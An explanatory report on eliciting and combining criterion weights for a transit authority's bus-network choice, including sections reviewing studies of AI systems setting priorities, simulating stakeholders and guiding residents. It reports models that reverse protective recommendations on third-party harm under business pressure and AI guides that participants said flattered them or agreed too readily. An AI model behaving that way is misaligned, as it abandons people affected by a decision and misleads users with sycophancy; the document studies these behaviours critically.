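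This reply works if the family has the three houses in mind and adjusts its answers to how much the houses differ, but the wording of the questions doesn't make it do so. An analyst can fix much of the problem by showing people the performance table first and then asking how much more the swing in cost matters than the swing in air quality. AHP would then use the same kind of judgement as swing weighting, with extra comparisons as a check. Adding a new plan can also change AHP's ranking of the existing plans, but that problem comes from how AHP scores the plans.

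### Weights from a ranking

Some analysts ask people only to rank the criteria by importance, then use a formula to turn the ranking into weights. People should still rank swings, because the formula doesn't account for the range of each criterion.

A simple formula is the rank sum. With three criteria, the first gets 3 points, the second 2 and the third 1, which normalise to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. The best-known formula, the rank-order centroid, takes the average of all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. For n criteria, the weight of the one in position i is

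w(i) = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

With three criteria, this gives

- first: (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.61
- second: (1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 0.28
- third: (1/3) / 3 = 0.11

The Department for Communities and Local Government reports simulations in which using centroid weights led to the best option in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. In the other cases, the chosen option's total was on average only 2 per cent lower than the best option's. That is a good result for a method that uses only a ranking of the criteria. Danielson's (2023) survey of such formulas, *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, finds that the centroid tends to give the top criterion too much weight. Newer formulas do better, especially those that also let people show how large the gaps between criteria are. In Simos's method, for example, people arrange cards bearing the criteria in order and insert blank cards wherever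 the gap is wide.

The following table shows the weights each method gives for the business association, which ranks cost first, air quality second and access third in every case. The last row shows equal weights for comparison.

| Method | Cost | Air quality | Access | Plan A | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 65 | 63.5 |
| AHP | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 68.8 | 63.0 |
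| Rank sum | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Rank-order centroid | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 75 | 61.4 |
| Equal weights | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50 | 66.7 |

The budget office and the association rank the criteria in the same order, so a formula that derives weights from rankings gives both groups the same weights and loses the difference between their cost weights of 0.7 and 0.5.

The residents without cars lose even more, because they put 0.8 on access and, with three criteria, the centroid never gives the top one more than 0.61. They also care equally about cost and air quality. If the authority accepts this tie, each of those criteria gets 0.19, and Plan C wins by 61.5 to 59.7 when the three groups count equally. If the form makes the residents rank one above the other, their arbitrary choice can change the result. Plan A wins by 61.1 to 60 if they put cost second.

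An analyst can also use a ranking without turning it into a single set of weights. Any weights that fit the association's ranking are a mixture of three extreme cases: all the weight on cost, half each on cost and air quality, and a third on each criterion. Plan A beats Plan B in all three cases, so it beats Plan B under any weights that fit the ranking. Plan C loses to Plan A in the first two cases and wins in the third. The ranking therefore rules out Plan B as the association's favourite, but the analyst needs to ask more questions to choose between A and C.

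### How well people adjust to the range

Swing weighting assumes that people can judge swings. Experimenters have tested this by changing a criterion's range and checking whether its weight changes in proportion. Von Nitzsch and Weber, in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (1993), found that people adjusted their weights by less than the theory requires. The bias was larger when people stated ratios between criteria directly than when a statistical procedure derived the weights from other judgements.

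Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three methods in two experiments: direct ratings of each criterion's importance, swing weighting, and the trade-off method. In the trade-off method, people compare two imaginary options that differ on only two criteria and adjust one option until they like both equally. The direct ratings hardly changed with the range of outcomes on a criterion, while the weights from the other two methods changed clearly but too little.

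*The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) collects results on how much people adjust a criterion's weight to its range, using an index that is 0 if they ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully.

| Experiment | Method | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Fischer | direct importance ratings | 0.12 |
| Fischer | swing weighting | 0.62 |
| Fischer | trade-off | 0.63 to 0.78 |
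| Von Nitzsch and Weber | mean of all results | 0.34 |

Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A buyer who gives price a weight of 0.7 compares an Accord, a Saturn and a Cavalier. They cost between $15,900 and $16,100, so price hardly distinguishes them, and the Accord is best on fuel economy, performance and style. With unadjusted weights, the Cavalier wins because it is $200 cheaper than the Accord. With fully adjusted weights, the weight on price drops to 0.18 and the Accord wins easily. At an index of 0.62, the figure for swing weighting, price still has a weight of 0.51, and the Cavalier beats the Accord by 5.1 to 4.9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The example is deliberately extreme, but it shows that even the better methods can leave too much weight on a criterion that barely varies.

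People may have reasons for holding on to their weights. Someone who has paid rent for years has a sense of what a large difference in rent is, regardless of which options are listed. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt asked students to weight criteria for choosing flats and sites for liquefied natural gas plants. Their results suggest that the students already had a plausible range in mind and saw no reason to change their weights when the researchers altered the list of options. Monat also describes six experiments by Beattie and Baron. The range made a substantial difference in only one, which used made-up scales of leadership and interpersonal skills that participants could not relate to anything they knew.

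Monat therefore recommends keeping people's importance weights and changing the scales instead. The 0 and 100 on each criterion would mark the worst and best levels that the decision maker can realistically imagine. Three plans with similar costs would then get similar scores on cost, and the weight could stay the same. This fits the way people talk about importance, and they wouldn't have to answer new questions whenever a plan changes. But somebody has to choose the end points, and moving them changes the result just as moving the range does. The transit authority would have to get all three groups to agree on the worst and best realistic levels for each criterion.

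### Splitting criteria and drifting towards equal weights

The list of criteria can also affect the weights. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight three objectives that were divided into three, four, five or six criteria. An objective got significantly more weight in total when it was divided into more criteria. This happened with several methods, though less with those that derive weights from judgements of whole options.

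An authority could produce this effect without meaning to. Suppose it divides air quality into nitrogen dioxide and soot. The association should split its 60 points evenly, 30 each. If it gives each 35, Plan C overtakes Plan A. Engineers tend to divide the criteria they can measure, so a criterion with plenty of data may gain weight over one such as dignity or convenience, which has only one line in the table.

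*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* proposes an explanation and a model for correcting the weights. It assumes that people start by dividing the weight equally among the items they are shown, then adjust it towards their real preferences but stop too early. Air quality would therefore start at a third of the weight if it is one of three criteria, but at a half if it is split into two of four. Stopping too early would also make all the weights closer together than people's real preferences are.

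In the bus example, this pull would create false agreement. If every group's weights moved halfway towards equality, the business association and the residents would both rank Plan C first. The authority might think it had found a compromise that everyone liked, although the residents actually prefer Plan B by more than 20 points.

Some researchers dispute that experiments have shown a uniform bias. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from averages over large groups, which tend towards equal weights anyway because people who favour different criteria cancel each other out. Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen then looked at individuals in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, and found that dividing a criterion could lower its weight as well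 as raise it.

They suspect that people's numbers mostly reflect a ranking and only partly reflect how strongly people feel. If the association ranks cost first, air quality second and access third, it may give them 100, 60 and 40 points. If air quality is then split into two pollutants, the association may give 100 to cost, 60 and 50 to the pollutants, and 40 to access. Air quality's weight rises from 0.30 to 0.44 (110 of 250 points), although nobody cares more about it than before. The rank-order centroid, which calculates weights from ranks alone, has the same effect. Air quality gets 0.28 when it ranks second of three, but the two pollutants get a combined 0.42 when they rank second and third of four.

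### The same person, different weights

*On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1997) reports the most useful comparison of methods for the authority, an experiment in which the same people used all of them. It was run on the internet with 407 participants, mostly students. Each participant thought of three jobs relevant to their own situation and chose two to five criteria for judging them. They then weighted the criteria by five methods in random order: AHP, direct weighting, swing weighting, the trade-off method and SMART, in which people give the least important criterion 10 points and work upwards.

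All five methods ranked the same job first for 69 per cent of participants and gave the same full ranking for 56 per cent. So for nearly a third of participants, the top job depended on the method, even though the jobs, criteria and scores had not changed.

AHP stood out because participants who used its standard scale made their most important criterion almost four times as important as the second. With swing weighting, the same people put the ratio between 1.2 and 1.5. The numbers attached to AHP's verbal answers explain much of this gap. Some participants used a different scale, on which "strongly more important" stood for 2.33 instead of 5. They chose each verbal answer about as often as the others did, so their ratios were much smaller, just over 2. People seem to have picked the words that sounded right without thinking much about the numbers behind them.

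Participants favoured certain numbers with the other methods too. In swing weighting, 62 per cent of them used only multiples of ten. The association's ratings of 100, 60 and 40 are also multiples of ten, and rounding to the nearest ten is too coarse to settle its choice. If it had given air quality 70 points instead of 60, or access 50 instead of 40, Plan C would have come first.

The experiment also tested the main objection to AHP by showing the ranges to only some participants. This made no difference to the weights, perhaps because people think about the ranges without a reminder, which would favour AHP. But all the participants had seen the ranges with the other methods, and they may equally have ignored them throughout, as Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen acknowledge.

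They conclude that practitioners can use any method, provided they know about these effects and preferably use more than one. This seems too relaxed for a dispute between groups. If the budget office used AHP and the residents used swing weighting, part of the difference between their weights would come from the methods. The authority should at least ask every group the same questions.

Most of this evidence comes from students with nothing at stake. In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) pointed out that nobody had yet reported whether the biases occur in real decisions. In one experiment in the thesis, learning more about the method reduced the biases.

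### Swing weighting on a university campus

In *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026) used swing weighting to study how Ruhr University Bochum in Germany could supply its campus with emissions-free energy by 2045. They interviewed 16 people, including managers, students, staff, energy experts and a member of a climate initiative. From the interviews they drew up 11 objectives, ranging from investment costs to the number of lorries delivering fuel. An optimisation model then produced 691 ways of supplying the campus, costing up to 30 per cent more than the cheapest.

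The researchers asked for weights only after the plans had been generated. They took the best and worst level of each objective across all 691 plans, allowing for uncertainty, and used these as the swings in a second round of interviews. Eleven stakeholders took part, counting a pair who answered together as one. When software generates hundreds of plans, their range is unknown until it has finished, so weights collected in the first round could have referred to savings that no plan offered.

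The interviews revealed two problems that a form requiring numerical answers would have hidden. One stakeholder gave no weight to having a diverse energy supply, arguing that more kinds of technology would need more staff. Staffing was already a separate objective, so this answer may have mixed two criteria that were meant to be weighted separately. Another stakeholder, with long professional experience of environmental matters, declined to weight the environmental objectives because the chosen measures did not allow a general statement.

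Most of the stakeholders also did not accept that a good result on one objective could fully make up for a bad one on another. The researchers therefore replaced the additive formula with one that penalises uneven plans. It raises each value score, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the power of 0.2 before weighting and adding, and then raises the sum to the power of 5. With the association's swing weights, this formula would cut Plan C's total only from 63.5 to about 60, but Plan A's from 65 to about 26, because Plan A scores zero on access. That penalty is hard to justify here, since the zero means only that Plan A has the worst access of the three. But the example shows that even accurate weights can mislead if the group does not accept the formula that uses them.

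The cheapest plan ranked between 50th and 200th for each stakeholder, and no plan was in everyone's top tenth. But every plan in any stakeholder's top tenth made full use of geothermal heat and the data centre's waste heat. The stakeholders could therefore agree on part of the system without agreeing on weights.

### When people have little time or training

Time was short even in Bochum. The utility companies took part in the first round of interviews but not the second, and the researchers asked in detail about the value of improvements only for the objectives each stakeholder weighted most heavily. A transit authority that wants to hear from residents between shifts will have even less time.

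Ranking the criteria asks the least of people. They can do it on paper or on a phone in a couple of minutes, so it suits a survey of thousands. It also avoids presenting a rough feeling as a precise number. The authority should let people rank criteria equally, and should check which plans the ranking rules out before applying a formula. A ranking is a poor substitute for weights when a group, such as the residents, cares about one thing far more than the rest.

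AHP suits people working without an analyst. The Department for Communities and Local Government reports that non-specialists generally find its questions attractive and easy, and software can point out contradictions immediately. But the number of comparisons grows quickly as criteria are added. Saaty's family had to make 28 comparisons for eight criteria, and the 11 objectives in Bochum would have needed 55 unless the analysts compared them in smaller sets. In the internet experiment, contradictions also increased with the number of criteria.

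Swing weighting needs only one rating per criterion after the first, so the 11 objectives would need ten. Its questions are harder to grasp because people have to imagine a network that nobody has proposed, and someone usually has to explain this to them. But people judge the differences actually at stake, and Fischer's results suggest that this makes them considerably more sensitive to the range than direct ratings do. The trade-off method is at least as sensitive to the range but harder still. In the internet experiment, 35 of 373 people gave trade-off answers that implied a weight of zero for a criterion they had chosen themselves.

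Asking people to divide 100 points among the criteria is the quickest way to get weights and probably the worst, since people tend to rate importance in general rather than consider how much the plans differ on each criterion. If the authority has half an hour with each group, it could show the performance table, ask the group to rank the swings, and use the remaining time to check the ratings that could change the group's first choice. For the business association, this means asking again, in different words, whether cleaner air is worth 60 points or 70.

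## Letting an AI system supply the weights

The AI system that proposed the three bus plans could also produce weights for them in seconds, so the authority would not need to hold interviews. The system might choose the weights itself, or it might role-play the budget office, the business association and the residents without cars and report what each would say. It might also leave the weights to the real groups and help them work out what they want. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model that explains a question well to a resident may still be bad at guessing her answer.

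### A model that sets the priorities

A model may not be neutral between the three groups, even though it belongs to none of them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, examined the priorities of two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. The base version had learned only to predict text, while the other had also gone through post-training, in which a developer teaches a model to follow instructions and act in ways the developer considers safe and helpful.

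Both versions read eight short business decisions, such as how to cut costs or whether to move a facility. In each decision, five stakeholders each made a reasonable request. In the cost-cutting decision, for example, shareholders wanted aggressive cuts, employees wanted no layoffs, customers wanted the same quality of service, and local communities wanted to keep their jobs. The fifth stakeholder, called sustainability, wanted to protect its programmes. Each version ranked the five by priority 50 times per decision, with the stakeholders presented in varying order.

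Park turned the rankings into weights with the rank-sum formula. In the terms of the bus example, the results are group weights.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders ranked first | 69% | 28% |
| Customers ranked first | 8% | 42% |
| Shareholders' average rank | 1.82 | 3.01 |
| Customers' average rank | 2.88 | 1.88 |
| Shareholders' average weight | 0.28 | 0.20 |
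| Customers' average weight | 0.21 | 0.27 |

Post-training changed who came first but hardly made the weights more equal. The distances of the five weights from an equal share of 0.2 added up to 0.316 before and 0.300 after. The maximum under this formula is 0.4, which a model would reach by giving the same ranking every time. Both versions therefore had fairly fixed priorities, and a firm that used either one would have adopted those priorities without choosing them.

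A similar change could alter which plan the transit authority chooses. Suppose a model ranks the budget office first, the business association second and the residents third. The formula gives them group weights of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, and Plan A beats Plan C by 64.2 to 59.4. If an updated version reverses the ranking, Plan C wins with 59.9, and Plan A falls to 42.5, behind Plan B. The performance table and the groups' own preferences are the same in both cases.

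The experiment can't show how strongly a current model would favour customers over shareholders. Llama 3.1 8B dates from 2024 and was small even then, and no other model did the ranking task. A base model is also poor at following instructions, so some of the change may come from learning to do the task at all. The decisions were deliberately generic and gave no figures for what each stakeholder stood to gain or lose, so a model given a full performance table might rank the groups differently. But an authority cannot assume it will rank them sensibly, and Park recommends repeating such tests whenever the vendor updates the model.

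### Telling the model what matters

An authority that disliked a model's priorities could try to correct them in the prompt. Park tested how much changing the context affects a model's recommendations, using 20 scenarios. In each, one option put safety, honesty, privacy or a similar value first, and the other served a legitimate business aim. In one scenario, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing while monitoring it or stop and look for the source.

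Four models answered each scenario 50 times without pressure, then 50 times under each of three kinds of pressure: a reminder of duties to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competition. A reversal meant that a model chose the protective option at least half the time without pressure but less than half the time under it.

| Model | Favoured the protective option at first | Reversals under pressure |
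|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 10 of 20 scenarios | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after post-training | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| gpt-5-mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The 67 per cent for the base model makes it look more open to argument than it was. In the ten scenarios that counted, it had chosen the protective option only 58 per cent of the time on average, so a slight push could tip it. Park measures the necessary push with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For a model that starts by choosing an option with probability p, the distance to an even split is

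−½ × ln(4p(1 − p))

This comes to 0.01 when p is 0.58, 0.51 when p is 0.90 and 1.61 when p is 0.99, so a model that starts out nearly certain is much harder to move. The two commercial models chose the protective option every time before the pressure began.

An authority should often want a model to be firm. Few people would trust a model that began to disregard food contamination because the firm was short of money, and neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty. They differed most on harm to third parties, where gpt-5-mini reversed in 78 per cent of cases and claude-haiku-4-5 in 11 per cent. A firm's choice of vendor can therefore determine which trade-offs its AI system will consider.

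The experiment used small models from 2025 and applied pressure through a sentence or two of context. It tested their recommendations, not their arithmetic. A model that resists recommending the cheaper option may still calculate correctly with a cost weight of 0.7 supplied by the budget office. An authority can avoid much of the problem by taking the weights from people and doing the sums in a spreadsheet.

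Park suggests, however, that organisations will be tempted to hand over to a model the very decisions that divide them, because its answer turns a political negotiation into a technical result. If the transit authority did this, it would be presenting a dispute between the budget office and the residents as something the software had settled.

### Consistent weights that nobody holds

AHP seems to offer a more rigorous way to get weights from a model, since its consistency ratio exposes contradictory answers. *LLM-Assisted AHP for Explainable Cyber Range Evaluation* (2025) uses AHP to judge cyber ranges, which are simulated computer systems for security training. A language model, prompted to act as a panel of experts from several disciplines, compares ten criteria in pairs. This replaces a time-consuming survey of real experts.

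*Doc2AHP* (2026) describes a more elaborate system in which several simulated experts read a set of documents and fill in separate comparison matrices. An optimisation procedure, guided by a simulated leader, then finds weights that are close to the experts' consensus and mathematically consistent.

But any set of positive weights produces a perfectly consistent matrix if each cell is filled with the ratio of two of them. The budget office's weights are 0.7 for cost, 0.1 for access and 0.2 for air quality. Cost is therefore 3.5 times as important as air quality, air quality is twice as important as access, and cost is 7 times as important as access, which is consistent because 3.5 × 2 is 7. The residents' weights give an equally consistent matrix but a different winner. The consistency ratio therefore cannot show which matrix reflects the residents' priorities, or whether either matrix reflects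 the priorities of any real person.

When real people contradict themselves, the contradiction is useful because the analyst can ask which answer they want to change. If software smooths it out, nobody makes that decision. *Doc2AHP* criticises purely numerical corrections for ignoring what the judgements mean, but it proposes consulting another AI agent instead.

People often fail the check that software can pass easily. Han, Benamara and Zaraté (2026), in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models*, asked ten pairs of law students to apply AHP to legal questions, such as whether a brand name is distinctive enough to count as "suggestive" or merely describes the product. After training from a specialist in multi-criteria methods, each pair worked on two of five sets of questions. The researchers discarded 12 of the 20 resulting annotations because their criteria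 were invalid or inconsistent. That left 60 questions with usable annotations.

They then had four language models answer these questions with and without AHP. Some versions gave the whole procedure in one instruction, while others divided it into three steps or among several AI agents. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
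|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AHP | 73.3 | 71.7 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| AHP in one instruction | 78.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| AHP in three steps | 70.0 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| AHP with hand-designed agents | 61.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 36.7 |
| AHP with automatically created agents | 81.7 | 65.0 | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4o-mini did better with two of the four AHP versions and worse with the other two, while the three small open models did worse with all four. GPT-4o-mini's best result with AHP was 8.4 points above its result without it, a difference of only about five questions out of 60. All four models are now old, and stronger ones may well follow the procedure better.

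Even a perfect score would be little evidence about the weights, because the legal questions have correct answers, unlike the choice of a bus network. In the test, giving more correct answers also did not guarantee more human-like criteria. Han and colleagues had another model judge which version's criteria were closest to the students'. For GPT-4o-mini, the three-step version was closest in 40 of 75 cases and the single instruction in only 13, although the single instruction gave more correct answers.

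### One model playing ten stakeholders

A model could instead try to predict what each group would want. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, had Gemini 3 Flash Preview play every participant in a study of Germany's energy transition up to 2050. It first played five experts, who agreed on 15 factors, such as the role of hydrogen and the strictness of climate policy, and on how each factor helps or hinders the others. A computer simulation then used these judgements to generate 10,000 possible pathways.

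A first screening removed pathways with implausible jumps or reversals. The model then simulated a panel of ten stakeholders: regulators, industry, civil society, grid operators, researchers, households, investors, unions, regional governments and environmental interests. The panel chose four pathways to compare and agreed on criteria such as feasibility, ambition and equity. Each stakeholder proposed its own criterion weights, which the panel discussed before recording. The panel then agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each pathway on each criterion.

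Each pathway's total was the average of the ten stakeholders' weighted sums, the same calculation that gave Plan C its 59.7 points. The panel used the ranking in a final discussion and settled on a pathway that reaches net-zero emissions with little hydrogen. In the discussion, the industry character wanted to expand the grid quickly, while the civil society character cared more about public acceptance and land use.

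The instructions had already favoured that kind of result by telling the panel to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050 and to justify any exception. The list of stakeholders also set the group weights, as it does in the bus example. Industry, grid operators and investors each had one vote, and all of Germany's households shared one.

A deeper problem is that a single model generated every character's lines. Ross and Ross prompted the characters to be argumentative and not to agree too quickly, and they mention that different experts could use different models. But the industry character can only raise objections that the model predicts industry would raise. Ross and Ross don't report comparing these weights with those of real German unions, investors or households.

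They do make a good case for trying the method. Real expert panels are usually small and hand-picked, a few confident people can dominate them, and reports rarely record who disagreed. A simulated panel takes days instead of months and costs very little to run again, so regions that could never pay for a conventional study could afford one. Analysts can also vary the panel's membership and see whether the choice changes, much as Cho and Wu did with attendance at transit meetings.

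The simulation also leaves a full record, in this case more than 250,000 words. A reader can trace a score back to the argument that came before it and look for mistakes, which is seldom possible with a real workshop. But the transcript contains only what the model wrote for the union character, so someone would still have to ask a real union whether it agrees.

### Comparing simulated residents with real ones

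Some tests of simulated citizens don't compare them with real ones. In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) held a simulated referendum on 27 combinations of bus fares, sales taxes and charges for drivers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 played representatives of communities in Chicago and Houston. Their choices were broadly similar to those of a mathematical model of travel, but less favourable to taxes. The similarity shows that the simulated voters were coherent, but not how residents would vote, because the mathematical model optimises travellers' welfare under its own assumptions.

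In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared language models' answers with those of 843 Americans from an earlier survey experiment. The respondents had said how much they would support affordable housing two miles and an eighth of a mile from home. Eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered the same questions in the role of Democrats, Republicans and Independents who rented, had a mortgage or owned their home outright. Each model had 720 sessions, 40 for every combination of party, housing status and question order.

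People's support fell by 0.465 points, on a scale from 1 to 4, when the housing moved closer. It fell by 0.285 points more among owners than among renters. Only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, reproduced this difference closely enough to meet the researchers' standard, and it no longer did when they looked at each party separately. One of the other models reversed the difference, and several showed almost none.

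| Extra fall in support among owners | Real respondents | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Republicans | 0.335 | 0.044 |
| Independents | 0.326 | 0.500 |
| Average of the three | 0.285 | 0.242 |

The model badly underestimated the difference among Republicans and overestimated it among Independents, and the errors partly cancelled out. Its answers also varied too little within each group. Across 27 combinations of party, housing status and question, the median variance of its answers was about a tenth of the human variance.

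The models' answers also depended on how the question was asked. Qwen's owner–renter difference shifted by 0.367 points depending on whether the near or the far housing came first, which is more than the entire owner–renter difference among real respondents. The real respondents showed no clear effect of order. In a separate test of three models, asking for a reason before the choice changed 21 to 35 per cent of the answers.

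Mistral 7B often gave incomplete answers. In one test, it completed only 29 of 180 matched sets, all from simulated Democrats. An analyst who dropped the incomplete sets might not have noticed that the remaining answers represented only one party.

Similar errors in the bus example could mislead the authority without changing the winner. Because the three groups accept the same value scores, each plan's average total depends only on the groups' average criterion weights, which are 0.43 for cost, 0.37 for access and 0.20 for air quality. If a simulation gave every group these average weights, Plan C would still win with 59.7 points, but it would also appear to be every group's first choice. No group actually ranks it first, so the authority would expect more support from the groups than the plan has.

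Newer and larger models may do better. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) notes that reported accuracy has improved as models have become better at reasoning and able to take in more text. But in a test on Korean policy questions described in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), simulated citizens did not reliably reproduce the population's opinions. The test included a comparison with a real deliberative poll, in which citizens give their opinions before and after discussing an issue. Even agents based on the records of real participants failed to match those participants' opinions in the first round, and they gave too little weight to arguments attributed to their peers.

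An authority can rule out a poor simulation cheaply before comparing it with people. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, propose three checks, which carry over to criterion weights:

- The opinion of an "average" person should lie between those of the groups. If the simulated groups give access weights from 0.1 to 0.8, the simulated average should not be 0.9.
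- Answers should stay much the same after a minor update of the model.
- Differences between groups should fit what is already known. Residents without cars should care more about access than the business association does.

None of the 2023 and 2024 models the researchers tested passed all three checks. On the harm done by false claims about abortion, GPT-4 gave almost the same answers when answering as a man and as a woman, though the researchers expected a clear difference. GPT-3.5 showed that difference, but its answers as a man and as a woman also differed on harmless statements, such as that a circle is round. A model that passed would still need to be compared with real people, because one that relied on a crude stereotype of residents without cars would easily pass the last check.

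### Conditions for simulating people

An authority that could simulate its residents accurately would still have to decide whether it should do so. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) point out that a good simulation of immigrant communities could help a government design better services or find the harshest way to deport people. They propose three conditions for using simulations in policy.

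Officials should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. Past data on the group may reflect discrimination, so a model that fits the data well can reproduce that discrimination and give it more authority. Once the model's output is in an official document, later studies may build on it.

The people simulated should also take part in the work, rather than only see the finished results. They should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, compare the results with their own experience, and have a formal chance to dispute the interpretation.

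Finally, the record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked it, so that somebody is accountable. The body that commissioned the simulation should not control the checking, and anyone the decision harms needs a way to challenge it.

These conditions remove much of the saving, at least for weights. An authority that has already brought residents together to design and check a simulation could use the same meeting to ask for their weights, which takes about half an hour. Luo and colleagues might accept that outcome, since they worry that simulations replace political argument about what people owe each other.

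Simulation makes more sense as preparation for consulting real residents. An authority could test its questionnaire on simulated residents to find confusing wording, or use them to generate objections that its staff had overlooked, and then discard the simulated weights. A mistake at this stage would waste some time but would not misrepresent anyone's views.

### Helping people to state their own weights

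An AI guide could explain swing weighting to thousands of residents at once, in their own languages and at any hour. It could also point out when two of a resident's answers conflict, but the residents would still supply every number.

Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) tested AI guides in a planning exercise in *Beyond the Townhall*, though not for eliciting weights. They recruited 200 people online to act as citizens of a fictional city. The city was considering a street redesign with more bicycle lanes and greenery and fewer parking spaces, adapted from a real project in Lausanne. The researchers randomly assigned 101 participants to read about it on a page with text and pictures, and 99 to watch narrated 360-degree videos with the same facts.

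All of them could then talk to two AI guides. Flo answered factual questions from prepared information, and Gustavo asked people to reflect on trade-offs and other points of view. Afterwards participants approved or rejected six aspects of the project, ranked them, and voted on the whole project.

Almost everyone used the optional guides. Participants wrote an average of 4.7 messages to Flo and 7.8 to Gustavo. People who had seen the videos remembered more than those who had read the page, and more of them described a benefit to specific other people when talking to Gustavo (63 per cent, compared with 44 per cent). The video group's questions to Flo also stayed somewhat closer to the material, but that difference could be due to chance.

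The material followed the city's official documents, which did not mention cost or timing, and 36 per cent of participants asked Flo what the project would cost. Finding such gaps through conversations would help a transit authority before it asked anyone for weights, since people cannot judge a swing in cost without knowing how large it is.

About 60 per cent of participants found each guide moderately or very helpful, and 53 per cent had high trust in what the guides told them. But one compared the AI to a salesperson for the project, and eight complained without prompting that the guides, especially Gustavo, flattered them or agreed too readily. A flattering guide would be bad at eliciting weights, because a guide has to tell people when their answers are inconsistent.

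The experiment cannot show whether the guides improved anyone's judgement, because the researchers varied the information format and gave everybody the same guides in the same order. Approval was also too high for the vote to show much of an effect, at 97 per cent in the video group and 95 per cent in the other. Participants had no stake in the imaginary street. When newspapers covered the real project, readers' comments were mostly hostile, and Gustavo did not sway the four participants who were entirely opposed.

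Parking drew more disapproval than any other aspect but ranked fourth out of six. Hausladen and colleagues explain that people did not think of parking separately, because removing it made room for the trees. Nearly two-thirds of participants' recollections about parking also mentioned such green benefits. A bus passenger could likewise count cleaner air as part of better access and also give air quality its own weight, so a good guide would ask what she had in mind.

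Guides can also influence people by suggesting weights before people give their own. *CritLens* (2026) presents a tool in which a language model drafts a tree of criteria, compares them in pairs and calculates weights, which a person then reviews. This saves effort, but people may adjust a draft too little, as they seem to when they start from equal weights. If a draft gave air quality 80 points, the business association could easily raise its own figure from 60 to 70, which is enough to change its choice. The guide should therefore collect people's own answers before showing them any numbers.

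Testing such guides on simulated people is quick, but the results could overstate how well the guides work. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026), the simulated participants exaggerated their preferences when editing text, which made the preferences easier to infer than those of real people. A guide that reliably recovers a simulated resident's weights may therefore fail with a real one who hesitates, contradicts herself and leaves some of her reasons unstated.

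A better test would randomly assign real people to an AI guide, a human analyst or a plain form, and compare the weights they give. It should also check whether the weights last. Hausladen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a chatbot that answered questions about ballot measures, in which people's gains in knowledge had disappeared a week later. The authority could ask each group again after a week, without showing its previous answers, and see whether the business association still gives cleaner air 60 points.

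## Combining the weights of different groups

Once the transit authority has criterion weights from each group, it still has to choose one bus network. Averaging the groups' scores selects Plan C, but a majority vote among the same three groups selects Plan A. The authority therefore needs reasons for its aggregation rule, the procedure that turns the groups' weights, scores or rankings into one result.

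### Four places to combine

The authority can combine the groups' views at four points in the calculation. The earliest is when the groups answer pairwise questions, such as how many times more important cost is than access. The authority can also combine the groups' full sets of weights, the scores those weights give the plans, or only the order in which each group ranks the plans.

Combining late keeps the groups' views visible for longer, but a ranking doesn't show how strongly a group prefers one plan to another. The budget office and the business association both rank the plans A, C, B, so the rankings hide the difference between a preference of 23 points and one of 1.5.

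As long as the groups share one table of value scores, averaging their weights gives the same result as averaging their overall scores for each plan. If the residents without cars gave Plan C 80 points for access and the other groups kept it at 55, the authority would have no common table to apply the average weights to. It would have to calculate each group's overall scores separately and combine those.

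### Merging judgements or merging priorities

Groups that use the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) can combine their views at either of the first two points. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) compares the two. To aggregate judgements, an analyst merges everyone's answers to each pairwise question into one matrix and derives weights from it, as if a single person had answered. To aggregate priorities, the analyst derives results from each person's matrix separately and then merges them.

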